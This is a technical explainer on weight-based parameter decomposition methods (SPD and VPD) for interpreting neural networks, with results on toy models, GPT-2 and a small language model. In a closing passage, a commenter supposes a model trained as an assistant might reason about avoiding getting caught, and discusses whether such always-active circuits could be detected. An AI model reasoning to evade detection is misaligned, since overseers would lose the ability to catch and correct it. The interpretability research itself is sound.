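| 40 features in 10 dimensions | Direction 0.996, length 0.935 | Direction 1.000, length 1.010 |
| 5 features, with an extra identity matrix | Not recovered | Direction 1.000, length 0.992 |
| 100 functions on 50 neurons | One component per function, some mixed | One subcomponent per function in the input matrix, one shared part in the output matrix |
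| The same task over two layers | More components mixed | As for one layer |
| 102 functions on 51 neurons over three layers | Not reliably recovered | As for one layer |

The extra identity matrix in the middle of the pentagon network, which passes on its two-dimensional input unchanged, tests the claim about feature splitting. A method prone to splitting could have given each of the five features its own piece of this matrix. SPD could use 20 subcomponents for each matrix, but it used only five for the features and two for the identity matrix, and reduced the others to almost nothing.

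In the 100-function network, APD had divided the output matrix into about 100 parts, roughly one per function. SPD instead found 50 subcomponents that are active together on every input, so they form a single part of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD's answer is right and that APD's came from a poorly chosen number of active components. SPD does match the network's weights more closely, but the researchers hadn't been sure beforehand which answer to expect, so this test can't show that SPD recovers a known mechanism.

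The decomposition SPD finds also depends on $\beta_3$, the weight of the importance loss. When $\beta_3$ was too high, SPD divided the output matrix into about one part per function, much as APD had done. When it was too low, a single input activated many subcomponents in the input matrix. High reconstruction errors gave some indication that $\beta_3$ was too high, and Bushnaq and colleagues consider SPD much less sensitive to $\beta_3$ than APD is to its top-k setting. Results for the networks with two and three layers also varied with the random starting point. Goodfire acknowledges that SPD "still exhibits non-trivial sensitivity" to its settings.

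### Whether real networks divide this way

Toy networks let researchers check the answer, but they also make the problem easier. Their inputs are independent and rarely active together, which suits a method that looks for parts used on few inputs. The researchers could also adjust the settings until the expected parts appeared, and group subcomponents by eye. With a language model, they would need an automatic way to group subcomponents and another way to tell whether the settings are right. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest inserting an identity matrix into a language model and checking whether SPD recovers it as one part. This would test the method in a realistic setting, although the inserted mechanism would be very simple.

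The method also assumes that mechanisms add up in the weights, which Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity, but the mechanisms' effects don't have to add up. For example, if two parts each contribute 1 to a neuron with a bias of −1, the neuron outputs 0 with either part alone and 1 with both. On an input that uses both parts, both count as important.

Interference is a bigger problem. If the pentagon network had no bias, feature 1 would also produce outputs of 0.31 for its neighbours. Removing the neighbours' parts would change these outputs to zero, so those parts would seem necessary even though they only contribute noise. A decomposition therefore has to allow errors about as large as the interference, and it may be hard to tell this noise from a small useful effect. Braun and colleagues note that existing theories of computation in superposition satisfy the assumption up to such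 noise, and that only experiments can show whether real networks do.

Even if mechanisms do add up, the loss may not settle which parts an input uses. Suppose the output is the smaller of 1 and $a+b$, so that either of two parts is enough. Any two importances that add up to 1 keep the output at 1, whether they are 1 and 0 or 0.5 and 0.5. With $p=1$ in the importance loss, all these choices cost the same. With $p=2$, which SPD also used, the even split is cheapest, so neither part counts as fully needed or fully removable. The loss can also leave unrelated computations merged. If two of them write to the same direction $u$, their sum is

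$$u\,v_1^{\top}+u\,v_2^{\top}=u\,(v_1+v_2)^{\top},$$

which still has rank one. If they are never active together, one merged subcomponent has the same importance cost as two separate ones. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, saw signs of such merging and added a penalty on subcomponents that many inputs need.

### Small transformers and GPT-2

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to text. The original importance networks process one position at a time, so if the activations for "bank" are the same in two places, a subcomponent gets the same importance in both. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the later "bank" probably matters more for what follows. Christensen and Smith added a small attention layer so that each importance prediction can take the other tokens into account.

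The method was tested on a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLPs. A special token appears once at a random place in a sequence and again at the end, and the model has to output the token that followed its first appearance. First, attention copies information about the special token to the position right after it. Then attention from the final position uses that information to locate this position and copy the identity of the token there.

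SPD recovered both steps. It used one subcomponent in each query and key matrix and one in the first layer's value matrix. These were mostly active at the positions where the task needs them. The second layer's value matrix used 11 subcomponents, with about five active at a time, probably because identifying one of 128 tokens takes more than one dimension. The first layer's key matrix matches each position to the next one. When the researchers left position information out of the query, attention to the special token fell from 1.0 to 0.09. SPD also needed fewer parts than a method based on SVD to match the model's output.

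The match was less close inside the model. The attention patterns differed from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.385 in the first layer and 0.002 in the second. Training only compared outputs at the final token, so attention elsewhere may have been free to change.

Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 Small on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little text, most of the subcomponents are unused and can learn a new calculation that gives the right answers. To discourage this, they replaced only a random selection of the model's matrices at a time, so that the subcomponents had to work alongside the remaining original matrices.

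The two sentences used 96 subcomponents. In the first MLP layer, two were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Removing their directions from the original model made it much less likely to predict the right sport and had little effect on other facts in a set of 100. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

This shows that the subcomponents matter for these predictions, but not that the first MLP layer stores the facts. Earlier research found that editing a layer can change a fact the model recalls even if the layer doesn't store it. Two sentences are also too few to separate a fact about basketball from everything else that distinguishes the two names. An attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still attends equally to every token, so the count of 96 leaves out some of what the model uses.

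Larger models may need a different training signal. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that the final output is too far from most weights to guide their decomposition. They train rank-one parts to reproduce the weight matrix's own output, and switch each part on and off with a latent that must also help reconstruct the model's activations. For one matrix in each of three models, a language model had to pick which of five passages did not activate a given part. It was right 57% of the time for Qwen-3-8B and 22% of the time for parts from the adversarial successor to SPD, while guessing would give 20%.

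However, their method gives up much of what set parameter decomposition apart. It doesn't require the parts to add up to the original weights, or the network to withstand their removal in random combinations. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of the method. Its parts may be easier to interpret partly because they follow activation features, which may not be the units the network computes with.

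## Weight decomposition of a whole language model

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) tests its parts with random masks, which rarely produce the most damaging combination. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues add an adversarial search for such combinations during training. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and apply it to every attention and MLP matrix of a small language model. Earlier work covered toy networks and GPT-2 on two sentences. As before, the constraint applies to the description of the weights, and the model itself does not change.

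### What the new loss adds

VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and their causal importances, which run from 0 (not needed on this input) to 1 (needed). Its loss has five terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VPD}}=\beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}}+\beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}}+\beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}+\beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}}+\beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}.$$

The stochastic, importance and $\Delta$ losses come from SPD, with small changes. The adversarial and frequency losses are new. VPD treats the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents as an extra part.

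**Adversarial masks.** In SPD, the mask on each subcomponent depends on its causal importance and on a number $r$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. VPD also trains on the values of $r$ that do the most damage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}}=\max_{r}\ \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}D\big(f(x_b\,|\,W),\,f(x_b\,|\,W'(r))\big).$$

Here $W$ is the original weights, $W'(r)$ the masked weights, $B$ the number of text sequences in a batch, and $D$ the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. If two parts contribute 3 and −3, random masks give an average squared error of 1.5, but the worst masks give 9. A language model has thousands of masks per token, so the gap between average and worst-case error can be far larger. Without this term, Bushnaq and colleagues got decompositions in which some masks made the model's predictions worse than random.

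To find damaging masks, the program repeatedly moves $r$ in the direction that raises the error and clips it to the allowed range. To save time, it carries the values of $r$ over from one batch to the next instead of starting over, and updates them three times per batch.

**A remainder.** SPD's subcomponents add up to the original weights only approximately. VPD defines whatever is missing from matrix $l$ as an extra part,

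$$\Delta^l=W^l-\sum_c U^l_c\,(V^l_c)^{\top},$$

so the sum is exact. But the remainder can have any rank, and it could end up doing most of the work while the simple parts explained little. To prevent this, VPD fixes its causal importance at 0, which lets the random and adversarial masks remove any share of it. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$ also keeps the remainder small by penalising the average square of its entries, much as SPD's faithfulness loss did.

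**A penalty on frequent use.** The importance loss allows unrelated computations to stay merged in one subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed subcomponents that seemed to have one role when the activation along the read direction was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. Let $s_c=\sum|g_c|^p$ be the total importance of subcomponent $c$ over all $T$ positions of all $B$ sequences in a batch. The new penalty is

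$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}}=\frac{1}{BT}\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c).$$

Suppose a merged subcomponent is fully important at eight positions, and splitting it would give two subcomponents that are each fully important at four. The importance loss counts eight in both cases. The frequency penalty, before dividing by $BT$, is $8\log_2 9\approx25.4$ for the merged subcomponent and $2\times4\log_2 5\approx18.6$ for the two separate ones.

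The logarithm can be justified in terms of description length. If a stored subcomponent is slightly inaccurate, the error recurs every time the model uses it, so frequently used subcomponents need more bits of precision. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the formula largely by trial and error and aren't confident it is the best one.

To predict causal importance, SPD used a small network for each subcomponent, with a single number as input. VPD instead uses one transformer, whose input is the activations at all layers and positions, including later positions. Later positions are relevant because a key at an early token matters only if some later query matches it. The published dimensions imply that this transformer has about 540 million weights, roughly 19 times as many as the matrices VPD decomposes.

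### The parts of a small language model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and was trained on the Pile, a large, varied text collection. VPD decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million weights, but not the token embeddings. It started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still in use at the end of training. On average, 205 were important at each token position. For comparison, writing out 24 matrices of rank 768 in full takes 18,432 rank-one pieces.

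Bushnaq and colleagues tested how well the subcomponents predict text under different masks, always leaving out the remainder. They also report the share of pretraining compute recovered. A share of 10% means the original model reached the same loss after a tenth of its training.

| Masks | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents kept whole | 2.72 | 82.4% |
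| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only importance above 0 kept | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only importance above 0.1 kept | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importance values used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only importance above 0.5 kept | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The damage looks larger when measured in training compute than in loss. Keeping only the 205 or so important subcomponents raises the loss by 0.23, which makes the model no better than one that has had 12% of its training. A model improves very slowly late in training, so a rise of only 0.01 is already equivalent to losing 18% of the compute. Random masks do better than removing the unimportant subcomponents because they leave half of each one in place on average. The "unimportant" subcomponents must therefore matter a little collectively.

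Bushnaq and colleagues found only one other figure of this kind: an SAE with 16 million latents recovered 10% when it replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4. VPD does about as well with every layer replaced, but on a far smaller model, and the comparison assumes that both models were trained with about the same compute efficiency.

### How much robustness is enough

The results are worse when an adversary chooses the masks. The adversary here starts from scratch and must use the same values of $r$ for a whole batch of 128 sequences. After 20 search steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, and the masked model could still produce text that wasn't entirely nonsensical. The divergence rose to 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so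 by 160 steps, removing supposedly unimportant parts makes the predictions much worse than uniform guessing.

Robustness matters because people want to combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model. Suppose the subcomponents in a set $S_1$ explain the output on one input, and those in $S_2$ explain the output on another. A network that contains both sets should then work on both inputs:

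$$f(x_1\,|\,S_1)\approx f(x_1\,|\,S_1\cup S_2),\qquad f(x_2\,|\,S_2)\approx f(x_2\,|\,S_1\cup S_2).$$

This rules out a lookup table with a separate part for every training example, because adding the parts for other examples would ruin the output.

Still, Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an adversary could exploit harmless noise. In a model that computes in superposition, each unused circuit may add a little interference. If 10,000 of them each add 0.01 or −0.01 at random, their sum will typically have a magnitude of about 1. An adversary that keeps only the positive ones raises it to about 50, even though none of the circuits is doing anything useful. Sharing $r$ across a batch limits this because the signs of the noise vary between inputs, whereas a systematic fault in the decomposition stays the same.

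This leaves open how robust a decomposition should be. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest asking which ablations someone would realistically make when studying or editing the model, and over which inputs. That seems sensible for a particular edit, but it gives no general threshold. They also want much more robustness and think it is achievable, so the collapse at 160 steps is partly a fault of this decomposition.

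### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with single-layer and cross-layer transcoders by replacing all four of the model's MLPs at once. VPD increased the loss less for the same number of active parts, whether they counted active parts per matrix, those needed to rebuild one MLP's output, or the total parameters of all active parts.

However, VPD learns to reproduce the model's final predictions, while transcoders normally learn to reproduce each MLP's output. VPD's advantage disappeared when the transcoders were also trained on the final predictions. The methods still differed in how well they coped with changed conditions. When transcoders replace four MLPs, each one can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The table gives the rise in loss for single-layer transcoders. Where it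 has only one figure, that figure is the best result.

| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Each kind of transcoder did well in the condition it was trained for and badly in the other. A transcoder that copied its MLP's function accurately would do well in both, so these transcoders had probably learned to compensate for one another's errors. This is evidence that training on final predictions can make transcoders less faithful.

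The comparison is weaker evidence that VPD is more faithful than transcoders in general. VPD's training masks many random selections of matrices, and the comparison includes no transcoder with similarly varied training. Transcoders trained to replace one MLP at a time increased the loss by only 0.13 to 0.19 when they replaced a single MLP, but by 0.56 to 0.99 when they replaced all four at once. The transcoders were also trained on 500 million tokens, while VPD's 400,000 training steps add up to about 13 billion.

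### Readable parts and feature splitting

To compare how interpretable the parts are, the researchers showed a language model several passages that activate a part and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Subcomponents did about as well as latents from ordinary transcoders and better than latents from transcoders trained on final predictions. They did this well only when the researchers ignored causal importances below 0.1, and scored much lower when these were included. Ignoring them is reasonable because removing them hardly changes the loss (2.95 against 2.94).

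The evidence on feature splitting comes from repeating the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 each time (by a slightly stricter count than the one that gave 9,972), while transcoders used nearly all their available latents. Accuracy and sparsity also stayed about the same, so VPD seems to use only as many subcomponents as the decomposition requires.

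Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for parts of a small decomposition that match several parts of a large one, counting a match when the cosine similarity between output directions was above 0.5. They found several matches for 57% of latents when a transcoder grew from about 4,000 latents to 32,000, but for only 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. The low figure for VPD is hard to interpret because its subcomponents often have no close match even in another run. When the researchers changed only the random starting point, a subcomponent's best match had an average similarity of 0.48 for the direction it writes to and 0.52 for the direction it reads from. Ordinary single-layer transcoders reached 0.81, and cross-layer ones 0.61. The constant number of subcomponents is therefore better evidence against splitting than the matching test.

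That disagreement between runs also bears on whether VPD finds a unique set of mechanisms in a model. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and they consider agreement between runs less important than faithfulness. If they are right, a single decomposition can still help predict what an edit will do, but its parts are not the only ones into which the model can be faithfully divided.

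### One attention behaviour in several heads

Researchers usually analyse attention one head at a time. SAEs and transcoders have had trouble with computations that several heads share, whereas a VPD subcomponent of a query or key matrix covers all the heads in its layer. For one head, the attention score between a token at position $t$ and an earlier one at $t'$ splits into a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

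$$Z_{t,t'}=\sum_{c,c'}\big(V_{Q,c}\cdot x_t\big)\ \big(U_{Q,c}^{\top}R_{\tau}\,U_{K,c'}\big)\ \big(V_{K,c'}\cdot x_{t'}\big).$$

The outer factors measure how strongly the two tokens activate the query part and the key part. The middle factor depends only on the weights and on the distance $\tau=t-t'$, which enters through the rotation $R_\tau$ that the model uses to represent position. Suppose the tokens activate their parts with strengths 2 and 3, and the middle factor is 0.5 for neighbouring tokens and 0.1 for tokens ten positions apart. The pair of parts then adds $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the score for the neighbouring token and $2 \times 3 \times 0.1 = 0.6$ to the score for the distant one.

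The model's second layer uses 15 query parts and 48 key parts, so each head has 720 query-key pairs. One head looks like a typical "previous-token head", since it puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one pair. Its query part is active on 96.7% of tokens and its key part on 99.8%, and their middle factor is large at short distances in several heads, including this one.

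They then removed query parts from the model one at a time. Removing this one sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, and removing any other had no visible effect. This is good evidence that the behaviour belongs to the layer rather than to one head. The heads seem to copy mostly different information from the recent tokens, perhaps because one head can carry only a limited amount, but the evidence for this is weak.

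The same query part also works with a different key part, which is important on the 16% of tokens that include punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to the most recent of these boundaries. Some heads attend only a few tokens back, while one attends much further back. A list of heads would not show that different behaviours share parts.

### A circuit for choosing a pronoun

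After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the subcomponents behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the decomposition fixed and learned new causal importances for this one sentence. The new values only have to preserve the probability of "her" while using as few subcomponents as possible. They did this once without random or adversarial masks, which is close to ordinary circuit pruning, and once with both.

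| Masks on the subcomponents left out | Circuit found without an adversary | Circuit found with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subcomponents | 6 | 150 |
| Removed entirely | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Four of the six subcomponents form a path that carries the information that "princess" is female. Two in the first MLP detect it, and two in the last attention layer copy it to the position of "lost". Removing just the last attention part of this path from the full model changes its top prediction to "his", so the path matters. One part in the path also responds to scientific text, so not every part has a single meaning. The other two subcomponents, in the third MLP, respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

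For the same sentence with "prince", pruning without an adversary again found six subcomponents in two paths. These subcomponents predicted "his" even when the researchers ran them on the "princess" sentence. The model may therefore treat male pronouns as the default and need evidence to choose female ones.

But the six subcomponents predict the word more confidently than the full model does, as Drori's pruned circuits could. They leave out the parts that would favour other words, and whatever counteracts those parts. An adversary can destroy the prediction by restoring some of what was left out. Even pruning with random masks gave a circuit of only 14 subcomponents, which failed the adversarial test just as badly.

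It is less clear that all 150 are part of the explanation. With only one sentence, the adversary can't be made to share masks across inputs, so it could exploit noise. Bushnaq and colleagues reduce this risk by letting it choose masks only for subcomponents that were already important somewhere in the sentence. Some of the 150 may still be there only to withstand an unlikely combination of masks. The researchers do not try to explain the complete graph.

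A test on another sentence avoids this doubt because no adversary chooses the masks for the ablation. The model has to close the angle bracket in "< u , v >", and gives the right answer a probability of 0.547. Removing a few subcomponents of the second attention layer's output from the full model lowers this to 0.015. But in a circuit that keeps only the important subcomponents, removing the same ones leaves the probability close to 1. The pruned circuit therefore doesn't predict the effect of a simple ablation on the real model.

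The connections in these graphs are estimates too. The influence of one subcomponent on another is

$$\mathrm{attr}(c'\to c)=\left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*} a_{c'}\,g_{c'},$$

where $a$ is a subcomponent's activation and the star means that the gradient ignores routes through other subcomponents. It is a local measure, with the usual weakness that it can miss the effect of a query or key when an attention head is already fixed on one token. Nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph alone. It shows which parts influence each other on one sentence, but not how the neurons combine them.

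### Editing the model through its parts

Since every subcomponent is a piece of the model's own weights, one can edit the model by changing it. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent in the third MLP that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all on the same character elsewhere. They wanted the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". They left the direction the subcomponent reads from alone and replaced the direction it writes to:

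$$W'=W-\Big(U_c+\alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o\rVert}\Big)V_c^{\top}.$$

This edit replaces $U_cV_c^{\top}$ with a part that writes along $-u_o$, where $u_o$ is the direction that makes the token "o" more likely. The minus sign is needed because this subcomponent's activation is negative on emoticons. For example, with an activation of −2 and $\alpha=3$, the edit adds 6 units along $u_o$.

The edit worked, but it also changed other predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues measured these side effects on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon and on text in general, and compared them with those of LoRA, a standard way to adapt a model by training a small addition to its weights. LoRAs trained on ten examples had smaller side effects than the manual edit near emoticons, but larger ones on general text. LoRAs trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects on both. The researchers chose this task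 because the model has a few subcomponents that are almost exclusively for emoticons, so the result is a best case. They also used the first editing method they tried, and suggest that a better direction could avoid disturbing the next layer.

A later experiment on the same model gives a stronger case for editing by parts. In *Exploration: fine-tuning with parameter decomposition* (2026), Bushnaq tried to remove the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. He first used training to rescale 16 subcomponents related to German. This worked with only a little German text, but it often also damaged French, Spanish and Italian. The reason was visible in the subcomponents' automatically written labels, most of which mentioned foreign languages in general, while only one mentioned German alone.

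He then edited the model by rescaling only that subcomponent, which meant learning a single number. The best scaling factor was negative. About four tokens of German were enough to raise the model's loss on German to the level of uniform guessing while adding less than 0.1 to its loss on English. LoRAs needed 32 tokens. The edit also left French and Spanish nearly unaffected, even though English was the only other language in the training objective. It did damage Italian, and the subcomponent was active on some Italian text.

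Bushnaq acknowledges that the small amount of German is partly misleading, because the decomposition and the labels had already used plenty of it. The effect on other languages is more informative. The labels made it possible to predict which edit would spread to French and Spanish, and a LoRA offers nothing comparable. When a commenter asked whether an SAE would have done the same, Bushnaq replied that there is no obvious equivalent, since SAE latents are directions in activation space and don't specify a change to the weights. One could instead subtract a "German" direction from the activations, but he had not tried it. It is therefore unknown how much of the success depends on decomposing weights.

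### Which description should be shortest

SAEs are trained to give a short description of a model's activations, and VPD to give a short description of the weights that each input needs. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the actual goal is a short description of the computation, including what happens at the neurons and in the softmax of each attention head. They regard the number and rank of the parts as a proxy for the length of that description.

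Counting ranks can mislead, since several separate circuits can add up to a rank-one matrix. The frequency penalty handles this case, but there may be others, and there is no general measure of how simple a part is. The researchers hope that interactions at the neurons are also simple, because parts that interact a lot would be hard to remove independently. Their first measurements suggest that many strong interactions occur within groups of related parts, though a few subcomponents interact with almost everything.

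Another limitation is that VPD finds subcomponents rather than full parameter components, which can span several matrices. VPD comes with a clustering method that merges subcomponents if this shortens the description. The method only detects when subcomponents are important at the same token, so it can't join a query subcomponent to the key subcomponent it works with at an earlier token. The researchers rarely used it, because most subcomponents were readable without it. Because the grouping happens after training, the adversary can also remove one subcomponent of a mechanism while keeping another, which makes the test stricter than it needs to be.

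### Larger models and circuits that are always active

In their announcement, Bushnaq and colleagues describe parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". There is still little evidence for this. Training VPD used about a quarter as many tokens as training the original model, and it also used a large network to predict causal importance. Applying VPD to a new model usually requires adjusting six settings, three of them extensively. The paper lists better adversaries and better importance networks as likely requirements for scaling up.

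*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) introduces Targeted Parameter Decomposition, which decomposes only the parts of a model that a chosen set of inputs needs. This takes substantially less computation than decomposing the full model. The method suits someone who wants to study or edit one behaviour, but it can't supply the complete inventory of mechanisms that someone would want when looking for unanticipated behaviour.

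A commenter on the announcement raised a more basic objection, that the method separates mechanisms by finding inputs that don't use them, but the circuits that matter most for safety may be active on a large share of tokens. For example, reasoning about how to avoid getting caught might be rare in ordinary text but common in a model trained as an assistant.

One of the researchers answered that VPD can find parts that are nearly always active, such as the pair behind the previous-token behaviour. He conceded that separating several circuits in one layer would be difficult if all of them were in use at every position. If each is sometimes inactive, separating them would in theory reduce the loss, but he didn't know whether training would separate them in practice. Circuits that are always active at the same time would stay merged even if it did.
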